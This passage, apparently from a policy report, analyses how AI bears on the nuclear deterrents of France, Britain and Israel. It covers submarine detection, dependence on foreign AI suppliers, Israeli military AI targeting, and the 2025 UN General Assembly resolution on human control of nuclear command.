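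The French navy's *Stratégie d'Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025) comes closer to linking AI and nuclear deterrence. It also mentions a risk of downgrade. Under the strategy, sailors who used to process data by hand would supervise largely automatic systems by 2030–2035. For 2035 it lists a new aircraft carrier, new maritime patrol aircraft and the renewal of the sea-based deterrent, and it says that systems will by then be designed around shared data, including the algorithms that run in real time during combat.

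Taken literally, this would put AI on France's next missile submarines, most likely for sonar and maintenance. The navy says a machine's operating data, for example, could reveal both a coming breakdown and a cyber attack in progress. Neither use would give software a role in ordering a nuclear launch. A missile submarine would gain less from shared data than a frigate, because it stays hidden by listening and hardly ever transmitting. The navy warns that more connections could expose a force to hackers and make its radio emissions easier to detect.

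### Macron's speech at Île Longue

Macron gave his second speech on nuclear deterrence on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the missile submarine base near Brest. He announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads, the first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026). He also said that France would stop publishing the total. The transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026), does not mention AI.

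Macron gave four reasons for the increase:

- Rivals' defences are improving. Russia and China are building more sophisticated ones, and the United States is following the same logic with its Golden Dome project.
- Regional powers are emerging. He said that the nuclear forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea were expanding fast.
- Adversaries might coordinate. He pointed to North Korea's support for Russia's war in Ukraine and to Russia's extreme dependence on China.
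- More states might acquire nuclear weapons.

The first and third reasons lead most directly to a larger arsenal. Suppose France wants 50 warheads to reach their targets. If defences stop one in ten, it has to fire 56, and if they stop half, it has to fire 100. If it has to deter a second country at the same time, it may need twice as many. In *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, Fayet (2026) similarly suggests that an alignment between Russia and China could change French targeting plans and require France to strike more targets. She thinks reassuring allies may have been a further motive, though French officials have always denied any link between the size of the arsenal and its role in protecting Europe.

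AI might be part of the first reason, because it could improve missile defences. But Macron listed Russian hypersonic missiles, a nuclear-powered missile, nuclear torpedoes and a project to put nuclear weapons in space. He also admitted that Europe had a glaring lack of the conventional forces needed to support nuclear deterrence. If AI had been an important reason for building more warheads, he could easily have said so.

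The omission is weaker evidence of French views on submarine detection. A speech on deterrence is meant to influence enemies as well as inform citizens, so a president who feared that AI might expose his submarines would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Macron said that *Le Téméraire*, the submarine behind him, would soon put to sea and disappear in "absolute discretion", but he would probably have said this whatever his advisers thought about the future of detection.

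The defence ministry (Ministère des Armées) was even more confident in *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a booklet it published that June. The booklet says that the sword will always prevail over the shield, and that any hope of a technological shield against French missiles is an illusion. It also says that the ministry models future defences and invests in critical areas to limit the risk of a technological surprise. These claims are consistent only if France keeps spending to stay ahead, so "always" is mainly a promise about future budgets. The booklet doesn't mention AI either.

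### Is AI still a "non-subject"?

Fayet found in 2023 that most French officials who worked on nuclear deterrence considered AI a "non-subject". None of the official documents she examined dealt directly with AI in nuclear command, and only a few academic papers did. She gives three main explanations: few people in France study these questions, many of them think AI is too immature to matter yet, and the French debate on deterrence is conservative, so bringing in AI seems to spoil its "purity".

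She describes two attitudes that discourage discussion of AI in nuclear command. Some people think it would be so dangerous that nobody should talk about it, while others think France would never allow it, so there is nothing to discuss. The division of work within the state also discourages discussion. Nuclear strategy belongs to the president and his personal military staff, so the joint centre that wrote about AI in 2018 was in no position to discuss it.

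France also has less reason than Russia or the United States to want fast software, because its nuclear posture does not rely on missile defences or an elaborate warning system. In 2023 it had no early-warning satellites. Like India, it can leave retaliation to a surviving submarine, so the president does not have to decide while enemy missiles are in flight. Fayet reports that AI is officially no concern for the credibility of the deterrent because France's posture is defensive and limited to a second strike. That description is too narrow, because France reserves the right to answer even a non-nuclear attack on its vital interests with nuclear weapons, and may first fire a single warning shot. Still, neither option requires a decision within minutes.

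At a parliamentary hearing, a deputy asked Emmanuel Chiva, then head of France's defence procurement agency, about AI and deterrence. Chiva replied that France's competitors and adversaries already used AI to make early warning more precise, but that this did not call the foundations of French deterrence into question. He added that France should keep watching for innovations, with 2050 or 2060 in mind. Those dates suit a submarine programme, since boats now under construction will still be in service then, but they seem very distant for AI.

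The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025) records a hearing on 26 March 2025 with Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI. Frank Giletti, a deputy from the far-right National Rally, said that the credibility of nuclear deterrence rests on absolute human control of the final decision. He asked whether increasingly autonomous weapons might erode that principle and what the government's doctrine was. Chappaz said it was not her place to comment and promised to pass his questions to the defence minister.

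Her refusal shows a division of responsibilities and perhaps nothing more. But the nuclear speech, the ministry's booklet and the 2025 review's summary of doctrine all fit the pattern Fayet described. The booklet is weak evidence, because it devotes little more than a sentence to hardened operations centres and secure, redundant communications. In mid-2026, French officials were still not discussing AI in nuclear command in public. They may well discuss it in private, as they presumably discuss cyber attacks on the same systems.

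A European early-warning project could make this silence harder to maintain. France and Germany launched JEWEL in 2025 to detect missiles with satellites and radars. Its operators will need software to separate real launches from false alarms, and AI is an obvious candidate. The ministry presents JEWEL as a defence against conventional ballistic missiles, but satellites that detect a launch cannot identify the type of warhead on the missile. Fayet wrote in April 2026 that the project was still at an early stage.

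### How weak conventional forces could weaken the deterrent

General Pierre Réal, who wrote about AI in 2019 while training for senior command, made the most direct French argument that neglecting AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Fayet quotes him as arguing that if a nuclear-armed state refused to use AI even in functions unrelated to nuclear weapons, some of the conventional equipment that supports its deterrent could lose credibility, and the deterrent itself might suffer. He thought the danger was greatest against an opponent that could also attack in cyberspace and in space.

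An enemy's use of AI could cause a French nuclear air raid to fail even if the missiles were as good as ever. Rafale fighters would each take off with one nuclear cruise missile, refuel from tanker aircraft and fly towards the enemy's defences. Conventional forces might open a corridor for them or stage a diversionary attack. If AI made the enemy's radars and anti-aircraft batteries much more effective, and the French supporting forces had not kept pace, fewer Rafales would get close enough to fire.

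This argument is sound for aircraft but applies less to the submarines, which carry most of France's warheads. Their M51 missiles have a range of around 10,000 kilometres, travel through space and need no escort. Conventional forces do help protect the submarines as they leave port. For example, Fayet mentions underwater drones that could clear the corridor out of Brest.

Réal also described how a rival might deter France from acting by boasting about the role of AI in its nuclear forces. If French leaders could not tell how much authority the AI had, they might hold back for fear of provoking a system that nobody fully controlled. The rival would not need better AI than France, or any AI at all, as long as French leaders believed the boast.

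### Computers in place of nuclear tests

France already depends on advanced computing to certify its nuclear warheads. It carried out 210 nuclear tests between 1960 and 1996 and none since. Scientists at the atomic energy commission, the CEA, now certify warheads through a programme called Simulation. They write equations for how a weapon's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, solve them on supercomputers and check the results against experiments. The Laser Mégajoule heats and compresses matter to conditions like those inside an exploding weapon, and another facility, EPURE, takes X-ray images. According to the Ministère des Armées, scientists used these tools to design and certify the newest submarine warhead, which entered service in autumn 2025.

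Fayet thinks the programme probably uses AI, but offers no evidence, and the ministry mentions only high-performance computing. AI would certainly be useful there. Scientists could train a neural network on thousands of detailed simulations, then use it to estimate the results of new ones much faster, so they could compare many more designs. But the estimates would be reliable only for conditions similar to those in the training data, so the scientists would still need experiments. They would also need records of past tests, which France has and could not buy from any AI company.

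Britain also stopped testing in the 1990s and shares some of this work. Under a 2010 treaty, the two countries pool technology such as X-ray machines and detectors, while each keeps full control of its own experiments. Both need a steady supply of powerful computers to keep their existing warheads reliable, but neither needs a frontier language model for this. The chips in these computers increasingly come from the companies that also supply the AI industry.

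### The case for sovereign AI

French ministers see nuclear deterrence as a model for AI policy. At the March 2025 hearing, Chappaz said that France had kept control of the technologies that mattered for its sovereignty by building an independent deterrent, relying on nuclear power and developing a robust defence industry. She said France was now trying to do the same in cyber security and AI. She did not suggest that AI threatened the deterrent.

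She acknowledged that France had far to go. Nvidia, the American chip designer, had a near-monopoly, and half the world's semiconductor production depended on one Taiwanese company. European companies had only 13% of the cloud computing market. France could still buy advanced American chips, but Washington might withdraw that permission. In the *Revue nationale stratégique 2025*, the government likewise calls French industry's reliance on the big technology companies' cloud and AI services a significant weakness.

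Some politicians' figures exaggerate the gap. Emmanuelle Hoffman, a deputy from Macron's party, told the Assemblée nationale hearing that the United States was investing 200 billion in military AI and China 150 billion, while France planned to spend 2 billion on defence AI by 2030. The American figure is larger than the Pentagon's annual budget for research and development, so it must cover many years or include much civilian investment. France surely spends far less than either country, but the ratio is probably not a hundred to one.

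France's main answer is a classified supercomputer for military AI at Mont Valérien, a fort outside Paris. Chappaz said it would be the largest of its kind in Europe when it arrived in autumn 2025, that it would not be connected to outside networks, and that only staff with security clearance would maintain it. The left-wing deputy Aurélien Saintoul complained that the ministry's AI agency had chosen the American manufacturer HP over the French company Atos to supply it. His objection is partly right, because France would still have to go abroad for spare parts and a successor, but cutting the machine off from outside networks makes it much harder for a foreign government to spy on it or switch it off remotely.

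The danger for the nuclear forces is indirect. According to the ministry, France controls its own warheads, missiles, submarines and communications, so its submarines could still fire if the United States withdrew AI services. A withdrawal would first affect companies and conventional forces. A long ban on chip exports might slow work on new warheads, but Chappaz did not make that argument.

### Britain's defence review and American suppliers

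Britain is similarly enthusiastic about AI in conventional forces and cautious about it in nuclear ones. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, led by the former NATO secretary general George Robertson, called for a rapid shift towards AI and autonomy in conventional forces. It proposed a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network that would let one unit find a target and another attack it. Its nuclear priorities were new submarines, a new warhead and the workforce to build them. The government accepted all the recommendations and promised £15 billion for the warhead programme during the current Parliament.

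In its 2022 AI strategy, Britain's defence ministry promised that people would keep political control of the country's nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems. The promise still allows AI to be used in planning, maintenance or the analysis of warnings. Like the joint proposal on human control that Britain made with France and the United States that year, it covers Britain's own use of AI but not what an opponent's AI might do to British submarines.

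In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the British government to seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command. In January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee criticised the Ministry of Defence because its use of AI was less ambitious than its rhetoric. The committee worried about Britain lagging in AI, but mainly because of the effect on the armed forces and industry in general, rather than on nuclear deterrence.

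Britain's nuclear dependence on the United States is older and deeper than its dependence on American AI. Britain builds its own submarines and warheads and can fire without American permission, but its Trident missiles come from a pool it shares with the United States. In 2014 a cross-party commission on Trident estimated that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, the British deterrent would probably last months rather than years. That would still give a government some time to negotiate.

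American AI companies could withdraw their services much faster. In September 2025 Britain's defence ministry announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company, that could be worth up to £750 million over five years. If Washington ordered such a supplier to cut Britain off, some military software could stop working within hours, depending on where it ran. This would not affect Trident missiles, because they steer by their own instruments and by sighting stars. American control over AI endangers Britain's conventional forces sooner than its nuclear ones, as it does in France.

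Britain has also moved closer to France. In July 2025 the two governments declared that their nuclear forces, though independent, could be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. A joint nuclear steering group first met that December. Macron said that senior British officials had watched an exercise of France's nuclear air force that winter for the first time. These steps only slightly reduce Britain's reliance on Washington, since France does not supply Britain with missiles.

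### Could AI find their submarines?

France and Britain each keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. If AI threatens their deterrents, it will most likely be by helping an enemy find those submarines.

In an interview that Fayet quotes, Corentin Brustlein, then at the French think tank Ifri, said that intelligence systems with AI could make missile launchers more vulnerable on land and under the sea. He feared that nuclear powers might then worry more about their arsenals and use them sooner in a crisis. In a 2016 paper for BASIC, a British think tank, David Hambling argued that large numbers of cheap drones could make it much harder for submarines to hide. Advances in AI since then might make such drones better at telling sounds apart and working together.

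Officials have been calmer about submarine detection. In its 2006 white paper on replacing the Trident submarines, the British government judged it unlikely that any radical breakthrough would greatly reduce a submarine's advantage over the forces hunting it. Parliament approved the replacement boats in 2016. The French defence ministry says depth, mobility, endurance and very quiet running ensure that its submarines can act even after a surprise attack. But the French government also lists a possible breakthrough in submarine detection among its reasons for keeping nuclear-armed aircraft.

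British policy towards Russian submarines suggests more faith in detection. Under its Atlantic Bastion programme, the navy plans to link ships, aircraft and underwater drones in the North Atlantic and use AI to analyse the sounds they pick up. If the government expects this to work against Russian submarines, it has to consider that something similar might work against its own. Russia would find such a network harder to build and maintain, though. Britain and its allies can lay and repair sensors from bases around the North Atlantic, while Russia would have to work in waters where NATO navies could find and remove its equipment.

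The size of the sea is still a missile submarine's best protection. A submarine that leaves port and travels at a quiet five knots could be anywhere within about 2,200 kilometres after ten days. Even if only half of that circle is water, the searcher has more than seven million square kilometres to cover. The submarine doesn't need to move closer to its targets, because its missiles can cross an ocean. AI can sort recordings faster, but it can't detect a submarine whose sound never reached a microphone. Stefanick's objection about false alarms also applies here, since the Atlantic is full of ships, whales and fishing boats.

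In February 2009 Britain's HMS *Vanguard* and France's *Le Triomphant*, both missile submarines on patrol, collided in the Atlantic. Apparently neither crew had detected the other boat, which shows how quiet these submarines can be. Sensors and software have improved since then, and the two crews were not hunting each other. But if two well-equipped submarines could get close enough to collide without noticing, an enemy will not easily find one of them from hundreds of kilometres away.

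An enemy has a better chance of finding a submarine near port, where it knows roughly where to look. French submarines leave from Île Longue and British ones from Faslane, on the west coast of Scotland. A Russian attack submarine or drone that detected a boat there could try to follow it out to sea, and would then have to search a few square kilometres instead of several million. Both navies therefore use ships, aircraft and other submarines to guard the way out. Longer British patrols incidentally reduce the risk because they require fewer departures. A navy makes about six departures a year with 60-day patrols and about two with 180-day patrols. But very long patrols wear out crews and machinery, and worn machinery tends to be noisier.

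The two countries would be in very different positions if this protection failed. France would still have its nuclear-armed aircraft, but the air force's Rafales operate mainly from three bases whose locations are publicly known, at Saint-Dizier, Istres and Avord. An enemy able to strike all three quickly could destroy many of the aircraft on the ground. Macron's plan to disperse aircraft across allied countries in a crisis would make that harder, and he said it would complicate an adversary's calculations. He did not connect the plan with AI or with doubts about the submarines, but it would be useful if such doubts arose.

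Britain has no nuclear weapons of its own except those on its submarines. It announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, but the bombs for them are American, and only the American president can release them. Closer ties with France might help a little. If Russia had an independent three in ten chance of finding each country's submarine, it would find both only about one time in eleven. But Russia would have to worry about the submarine it had missed only if it believed that one country would use nuclear weapons on the other's behalf.

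Russia's sonar, drones and access to the Atlantic matter more to French and British submarines than any French or British lag behind the United States and China in AI, because Russia is also outside the AI frontier. China could change this by giving Russia better technology. Macron's concern about coordination between adversaries could cover such help, though he did not mention it.

### France, Britain and the four-part test

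French and British governments both name AI constantly in their defence documents.

France and Britain rarely connect AI to the survival of nuclear weapons. Chiva did so only to say that AI in early warning leaves the foundations of French deterrence intact, and the French navy merely lists its new missile submarines among the forces of a data-centred fleet. Réal, an officer in training, and Brustlein, a researcher, made the connection more fully. The British government's 2022 promise concerns human control of its own nuclear weapons, not their survival.

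The French government compares France with the United States and China, and warns that lagging in AI could cause the country to lose its strategic rank. It does not say that the lag could leave France unable to retaliate. British politicians also complain of slow progress, but the parliamentary committee's criticism described above was not about the deterrent.

Both countries have changed their conventional forces because of AI. France has set up a defence AI agency with a classified supercomputer, and Britain has planned its targeting web and Atlantic Bastion. They have other reasons for their nuclear programmes. Macron attributed the expansion of France's arsenal to rivals' defences and a more dangerous world, and Britain decided to replace its submarines years before ChatGPT appeared.

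## Israel's military AI and its undeclared arsenal

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so its officials cannot say publicly how AI might affect those weapons. They otherwise talk freely about AI. They describe it as a source of national strength, and in late 2026 the head of the armed forces warned that it was helping Israel's enemies catch up.

### A policy of neither admitting nor denying

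Israelis call the policy *amimut*, or ambiguity. Deterrence theory holds that a state should make clear what weapons it has and when it would use them, but Israel discloses neither. According to *Israel's nuclear amimut policy and its consequences*, the policy has nevertheless deterred attacks with unconventional weapons and spared Israel the hostile reaction that an arms build-up usually provokes. Its deterrent effect is hard to test, since Israel's enemies may have had other reasons not to use such weapons.

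Israel has long promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then its ambassador in Washington, told an American defence official, Paul Warnke, that introducing a weapon meant testing it and publicly declaring it. Cohen and Burr (2006) write that Warnke concluded Israel already had the bomb. The United States went along with the policy. Declassified papers at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that in February 1970 Rabin said Israel had no intention of signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The White House then ended its secret annual visits to the nuclear site at Dimona.

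An Israeli government paper on AI in nuclear command would reveal that Israel has a nuclear command. Officials would therefore keep quiet whether or not they were worried about AI, so outsiders cannot infer their views from their silence.

The secrecy may go further than the policy requires. In *The Routinization of Nuclear Ambiguity*, a 2016 article for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, Adam Raz argued that secrecy had spread from facts about the weapons to almost any subject connected with them. It seems Israelis could debate in principle whether a machine should ever influence a nuclear decision without confirming anything about Israel's arsenal. A new law might encourage such a debate inside the government. According to the BESA Center (2026), another Israeli institute, any new government must now write a national security strategy within 150 days, but the nuclear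 parts will probably stay classified.

### Indirect evidence

Outsiders' knowledge of the arsenal comes from leaks, satellite images, declassified American papers and occasional slips. In 1986 a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, described the work at Dimona to a British newspaper. NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran’s nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own* cites an estimate by Kristensen and Korda that Israel has been able to fire nuclear warheads since the early 1970s. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that in 2025 Israel stepped up construction at a new site near Dimona, which SIPRI thinks could be related to nuclear weapons. In November 2023 an Israeli minister, Amichai Eliyahu, said dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was one possibility, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings.

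This evidence is about warheads and intentions, and includes little about software. The most relevant work for AI is *Israel's NC3 Profile* by the historian Avner Cohen (2019), which identifies two principles in Israeli thinking about nuclear command. Israel keeps the nuclear parts of a weapon, such as the plutonium core, physically separate from the missiles and aircraft that would carry it, and has different organisations look after each. It also divides authority between two tiers at various levels.

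If Israel still follows these principles, it could hardly automate a launch. A false order from software could not fire a weapon until people from more than one organisation had assembled it. Submarines may be an exception, because a submarine at sea could not retaliate if the warheads for its cruise missiles were stored on land. Israel voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, but the vote doesn't show whether Israel uses AI in its own nuclear command.

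### AI as a source of national strength

Netanyahu has presented AI as a way for a small country to be powerful. At a cabinet meeting on data centres he said that Israel "needs to have immense power", according to JNS, a Jewish news agency. In October 2025 he appointed Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general, to head a new National AI Directorate in his office. Askal used to command Unit 9900, which analyses satellite and aerial images. The cabinet approved the directorate's first work plan in May 2026, and the prime minister's office said it would ensure "Israel's technological superiority", according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*.

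A larger national programme followed on 16 June. *Israel’s New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, quotes Netanyahu's aim of making Israel "an AI superpower, just as we did with cyber". Israel National News reported him as saying AI would affect the country's security and international standing as well as its economy. At the launch in August, he warned those who could not keep up would be "left behind", according to The Jerusalem Post.

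The same newspaper judged in June that Israel was strong in cyber security but behind in AI more broadly. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reports that the August plan was the fourth since 2019 and that Netanyahu's office was promoting the directorate as elections approached. By its account, the plan does not address three central questions: whether to build a supercomputer, whether to develop an Israeli language model, and where to find enough electricity.

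The government has at least promised more computing power. The June decision includes publicly controlled computing infrastructure and a national quantum computer, according to New Kerala's *Israel Approves National AI Plan to Boost Technological Self-Reliance* (2026). Energy minister Eli Cohen said at the data-centre meeting that Israel would double the number of power stations under construction. It had originally planned two by the end of the decade.

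The directorate has a small initial budget of 120 million shekels, mostly for 2026, and 20 posts. An earlier national programme was allowed up to 500 million shekels for 2023 to 2026, according to the State Comptroller of Israel. Globes reported in July 2026 that the army's build-up plan is worth 350 billion shekels. That is almost 3,000 times the directorate's initial budget. Much of Israel's spending on military AI is presumably part of that plan, so the directorate's budget is a poor measure of the total.

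### New bodies in the armed forces

The defence establishment acted before the prime minister's office. On 1 January 2025 the defence ministry announced an AI and Autonomy Administration to lead research and development for all the services. *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2025) lists maintaining the army's "operational edge" among the administration's purposes. Eyal Zamir, then the ministry's director general, initiated the administration and later became chief of staff.

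In September 2026 Zamir announced a military branch for unmanned systems and AI. *Robotics wars* (Swan, 2026) describes it as overseeing robots in the air, on land and at sea. Calcalist's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* says that some of these systems would work beside soldiers and others would carry out missions alone. Zamir planned to open the branch by early December, but on 2 December Sky News Arabia still described it as being set up.

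The military also created an AI division within its communications and cyber defence directorate. At a forum for generals and brigade commanders in November, Zamir said that commanders who could not make full use of technology would fail in their missions. According to The Yeshiva World's *IDF Chief Unveils New Branch For Artificial Intelligence And Unmanned Systems*, he expects AI to become central to intelligence and decision-making. He was describing the armed forces as a whole, but a much smaller group makes nuclear decisions.

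### Choosing targets in Gaza

Israel's most disputed use of AI is in choosing targets. The army has acknowledged a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system had produced 100 in a day.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender, in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers. Lavender used surveillance data to score residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said they knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Some of the officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before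 approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was male.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. Part of the difference between the two accounts is that the army described its rules, while the officers described what they did under pressure. Human rights groups argue that a human check of a few seconds is no real safeguard. The army has not released the records that would show how long the checks usually took.

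This dispute also matters for nuclear weapons, although no one suggests Israel uses such a system to choose nuclear targets. Several nuclear-armed governments promise that people will make the final decision. If the officers' account is right, a person can formally make a decision but do little more than accept a machine's recommendation.

### The fighting with Iran

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and missile forces for 12 days. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped sift the large amounts of data used to choose targets. This is plausible, but nobody outside the operation can say how much AI added to what agents, intercepted communications and aircraft contributed.

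Israel said it had put about half of Iran's missile launchers out of action. Israeli aircraft could fly over much of Iran almost freely, and Iran was far behind in AI, yet it was still firing missiles on the last morning of the war. That level of damage was enough for a conventional campaign, but it would not have disarmed a nuclear-armed state.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Yaakov Amidror urges Israeli defense innovation after drone failures* reports that Amidror, a former national security adviser, credited the army's recent achievements to technological superiority. His claim covers technology in general, which includes stealth aircraft and precise bombs. The defence ministry has been similarly broad. Yaron Sarig, its head of AI and autonomy, says in the ministry's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025) that Israel deployed "tens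 of thousands of autonomous systems", from drone swarms to ground robots, but he doesn't say how many could choose a target without a person.

Automation has a longer history in air defence. Iron Dome, in service since 2011, calculates where an incoming rocket will land and normally fires only if the rocket threatens people or important sites. The basic calculation is physics and needs no machine learning, though AI can help classify objects detected by radar and choose which interceptor to use. Israel reported stopping about 86% of Iran's ballistic missiles in June 2025. But in July 2026, Amidror called Israel's defence against drones a failure.

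### Fear of losing the lead

Zamir gave the clearest official warning on 2 December 2026, when he told a defence conference in Tel Aviv that AI was "allowing our enemies to narrow technology gaps which took us decades to establish", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*. His concern differs from that of France and India, which worry about falling behind a stronger AI power. Israel is ahead of Iran and the armed groups it fights, but they can download open-weight models and buy cheap drones to acquire abilities that Israel developed at great expense.

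Amir Baram, the defence ministry's director general, gave another reason for concern at the same conference. Israel had used "a large part of our technological surprises" in three years of war and had to develop new ones, he said in a speech reported in Israel National News' *Defense chief* (2026). Enemies can study a weapon once they have seen it. Baram promised heavy investment in research, space and unmanned systems. The next day, President Isaac Herzog said that Israel's "imperative to survive" required it to stay at the forefront of AI and other technologies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Isaac Herzog*.

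All three men were addressing the defence industry, where talk of danger helps to justify spending. But civilian officials have given similar warnings. In April 2026 the Israel Innovation Authority said in a draft strategy, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI*, that the country's position in high technology could erode without a plan suited to AI.

Askal worries more about dependence. He said in November that countries without a plan would lose much of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years, as AI took over electricity, water and health care. In a crisis, a government might find it no longer controlled these services, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. Microsoft already withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September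 2025, after the Guardian reported that military intelligence was using the company's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. An opinion article in November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel built the Iron Dome*, argued that the 2027 budget should pay for an Israeli frontier model, so that the country would not have to ask permission to defend itself.

One of Israel's plans would extend its lead in satellite surveillance, the capability that matters most for finding missiles. Avi Berger, the defence ministry's head of space, said at the December conference that Israel would deploy hundreds of satellites over the next few years and use AI on board and in ground stations to process the data. If each satellite passed over a target as often as one of Planet's SkySats does, 300 of them would make about 86 passes a day, or one every 17 minutes. Some of the satellites will surely serve other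 purposes, such as communications, but a launcher crew in Iran would still have much less time to move unseen.

### What a smaller lead could mean for nuclear weapons

Israeli leaders have argued since the early 1960s about how far conventional strength can replace nuclear weapons. Yigal Allon, a former general, wanted to rely on a superior conventional army and feared that an openly nuclear Middle East would be less stable. Moshe Dayan and Shimon Peres had more confidence in the nuclear programme. Israel built both a strong conventional army and nuclear weapons, and kept the nuclear weapons undeclared.

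More recent writers follow the same logic. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Israel's Nuclear Deterrence* says that Israel would rely on nuclear deterrence only after exhausting conventional deterrence, but adds that nuclear weapons might also deter a very large conventional attack. JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) also says they are relevant to avoiding conventional war. If Israel's conventional edge shrank, its enemies might be more willing to attack, and Israeli leaders might issue nuclear threats earlier or more openly.

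The war of October 1973 gives this theory some support. Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise and made rapid gains, and Dayan, then defence minister, reportedly responded by proposing to prepare a nuclear demonstration. But according to a government adviser whom Cohen later interviewed, Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Israel went on to win the war by conventional means.

AI could also cause a setback by helping an enemy get more missiles past Israel's defenses. If an enemy fired 500 missiles and Israel stopped 86% of them, 70 would get through. If the enemy used AI to improve its decoys and coordinate its attacks, and Israel's success rate fell to 70%, 150 would get through. Israel's leaders might then look for a stronger threat to deter the next attack.

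This extension to AI is an inference. The strategists cited here write about conventional deterrence in general, and Zamir says that AI is narrowing the gap but draws no nuclear conclusion from it. An Israeli analyst may have made the full argument in Hebrew or in a classified paper. The argument is also open to doubt, because Israel could respond to a smaller lead by buying more interceptors or asking for more American help, and both would probably be easier than threatening to use weapons it does not admit to having.

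Some Israeli strategists already want their country to rely more openly on nuclear weapons, for reasons unrelated to AI. Louis René Beres urged a move beyond ambiguity in INSS's *Changing Direction?* in 2014. BESA Center's *Creating Israel’s National Security Strategy* recommended "selective nuclear disclosure" in June 2026, arguing that Iran and others would otherwise keep threatening Israel with powerful non-nuclear missiles. Israel had shown its conventional superiority over Iran only months earlier, so the case for disclosure was that this superiority had failed to end the threat, not that Israel was losing its advantage.

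AI might also endanger the arsenal itself. Israel covers only about 22,000 square kilometres, so its missile trucks have far less room to hide than a large country's. Until 2020, American rules kept US companies from selling satellite images of Israel sharper than two metres. Sharper commercial images and AI to sort them could help an enemy watch Israeli bases, though Iran would still need accurate missiles that could get past Israel's defences. Submarines are the natural solution for such a small country, and Israel bought them from Germany well before the current wave of AI.

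### Israel and the four-part test

Israeli leaders name AI constantly, and Herzog connected it with national survival.

They do not link it to the survival, penetration or command of Israel's nuclear weapons, and official policy prevents them from doing so. Israel's record therefore provides no evidence on this part of the test, whether reassuring or worrying.

Zamir sees a danger in Israel's shrinking AI lead over regional enemies, while Askal sees one in its dependence on foreign companies. Neither says that a lag behind the United States or China could leave Israel unable to retaliate. The United States is Israel's closest ally, so an American lead is mainly a problem if Washington or an American company withholds its technology.

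Israel has reorganised its conventional forces around AI and plans to put it on satellites. SIPRI believes Israel is also modernising its nuclear arsenal, but the government has not explained the construction near Dimona, and no public evidence connects it with AI.

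## How these states vote and speak on human control of nuclear weapons

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly held its first vote on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

Resolution 80/23 is about human control, the principle that people, not machines, decide on the use of nuclear weapons. This issue is separate from the AI gap. A state could keep people in full control of its own weapons and still use AI to look for a rival's, so even unanimous support for the resolution would not have made Pakistani or Russian launchers any harder to find.

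### What the Assembly demanded

Mexico drafted the resolution after consultations that began in July 2025. In the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly takes four steps:

- It demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines which affirm that AI in these systems will stay under human control and will not start a decision on nuclear use by itself.
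- It asks existing disarmament bodies to develop shared definitions and confidence-building measures.
- It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, the 81st, in autumn 2026.

The concerns behind this, set out in the preamble, are that AI could reduce oversight, distort the information leaders receive and leave them less time to act. AI could also malfunction, give intruders access or produce confident but false outputs (hallucinations).

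The resolution is not legally binding, and the Assembly cannot check compliance. The First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, voted on the text on 31 October. Mexico stressed that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new body, according to a machine-made transcript (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)). Three days after the vote, Egypt complained in the committee that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition to reach agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support the text (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)).

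The request to publish policies may not apply to all nuclear-armed states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reserves the term "nuclear-weapon State" for the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Pakistan and Israel could argue that the request does not apply to them. India and North Korea would find that harder to argue, since both call themselves nuclear-weapon states.

### The votes and the stated reasons

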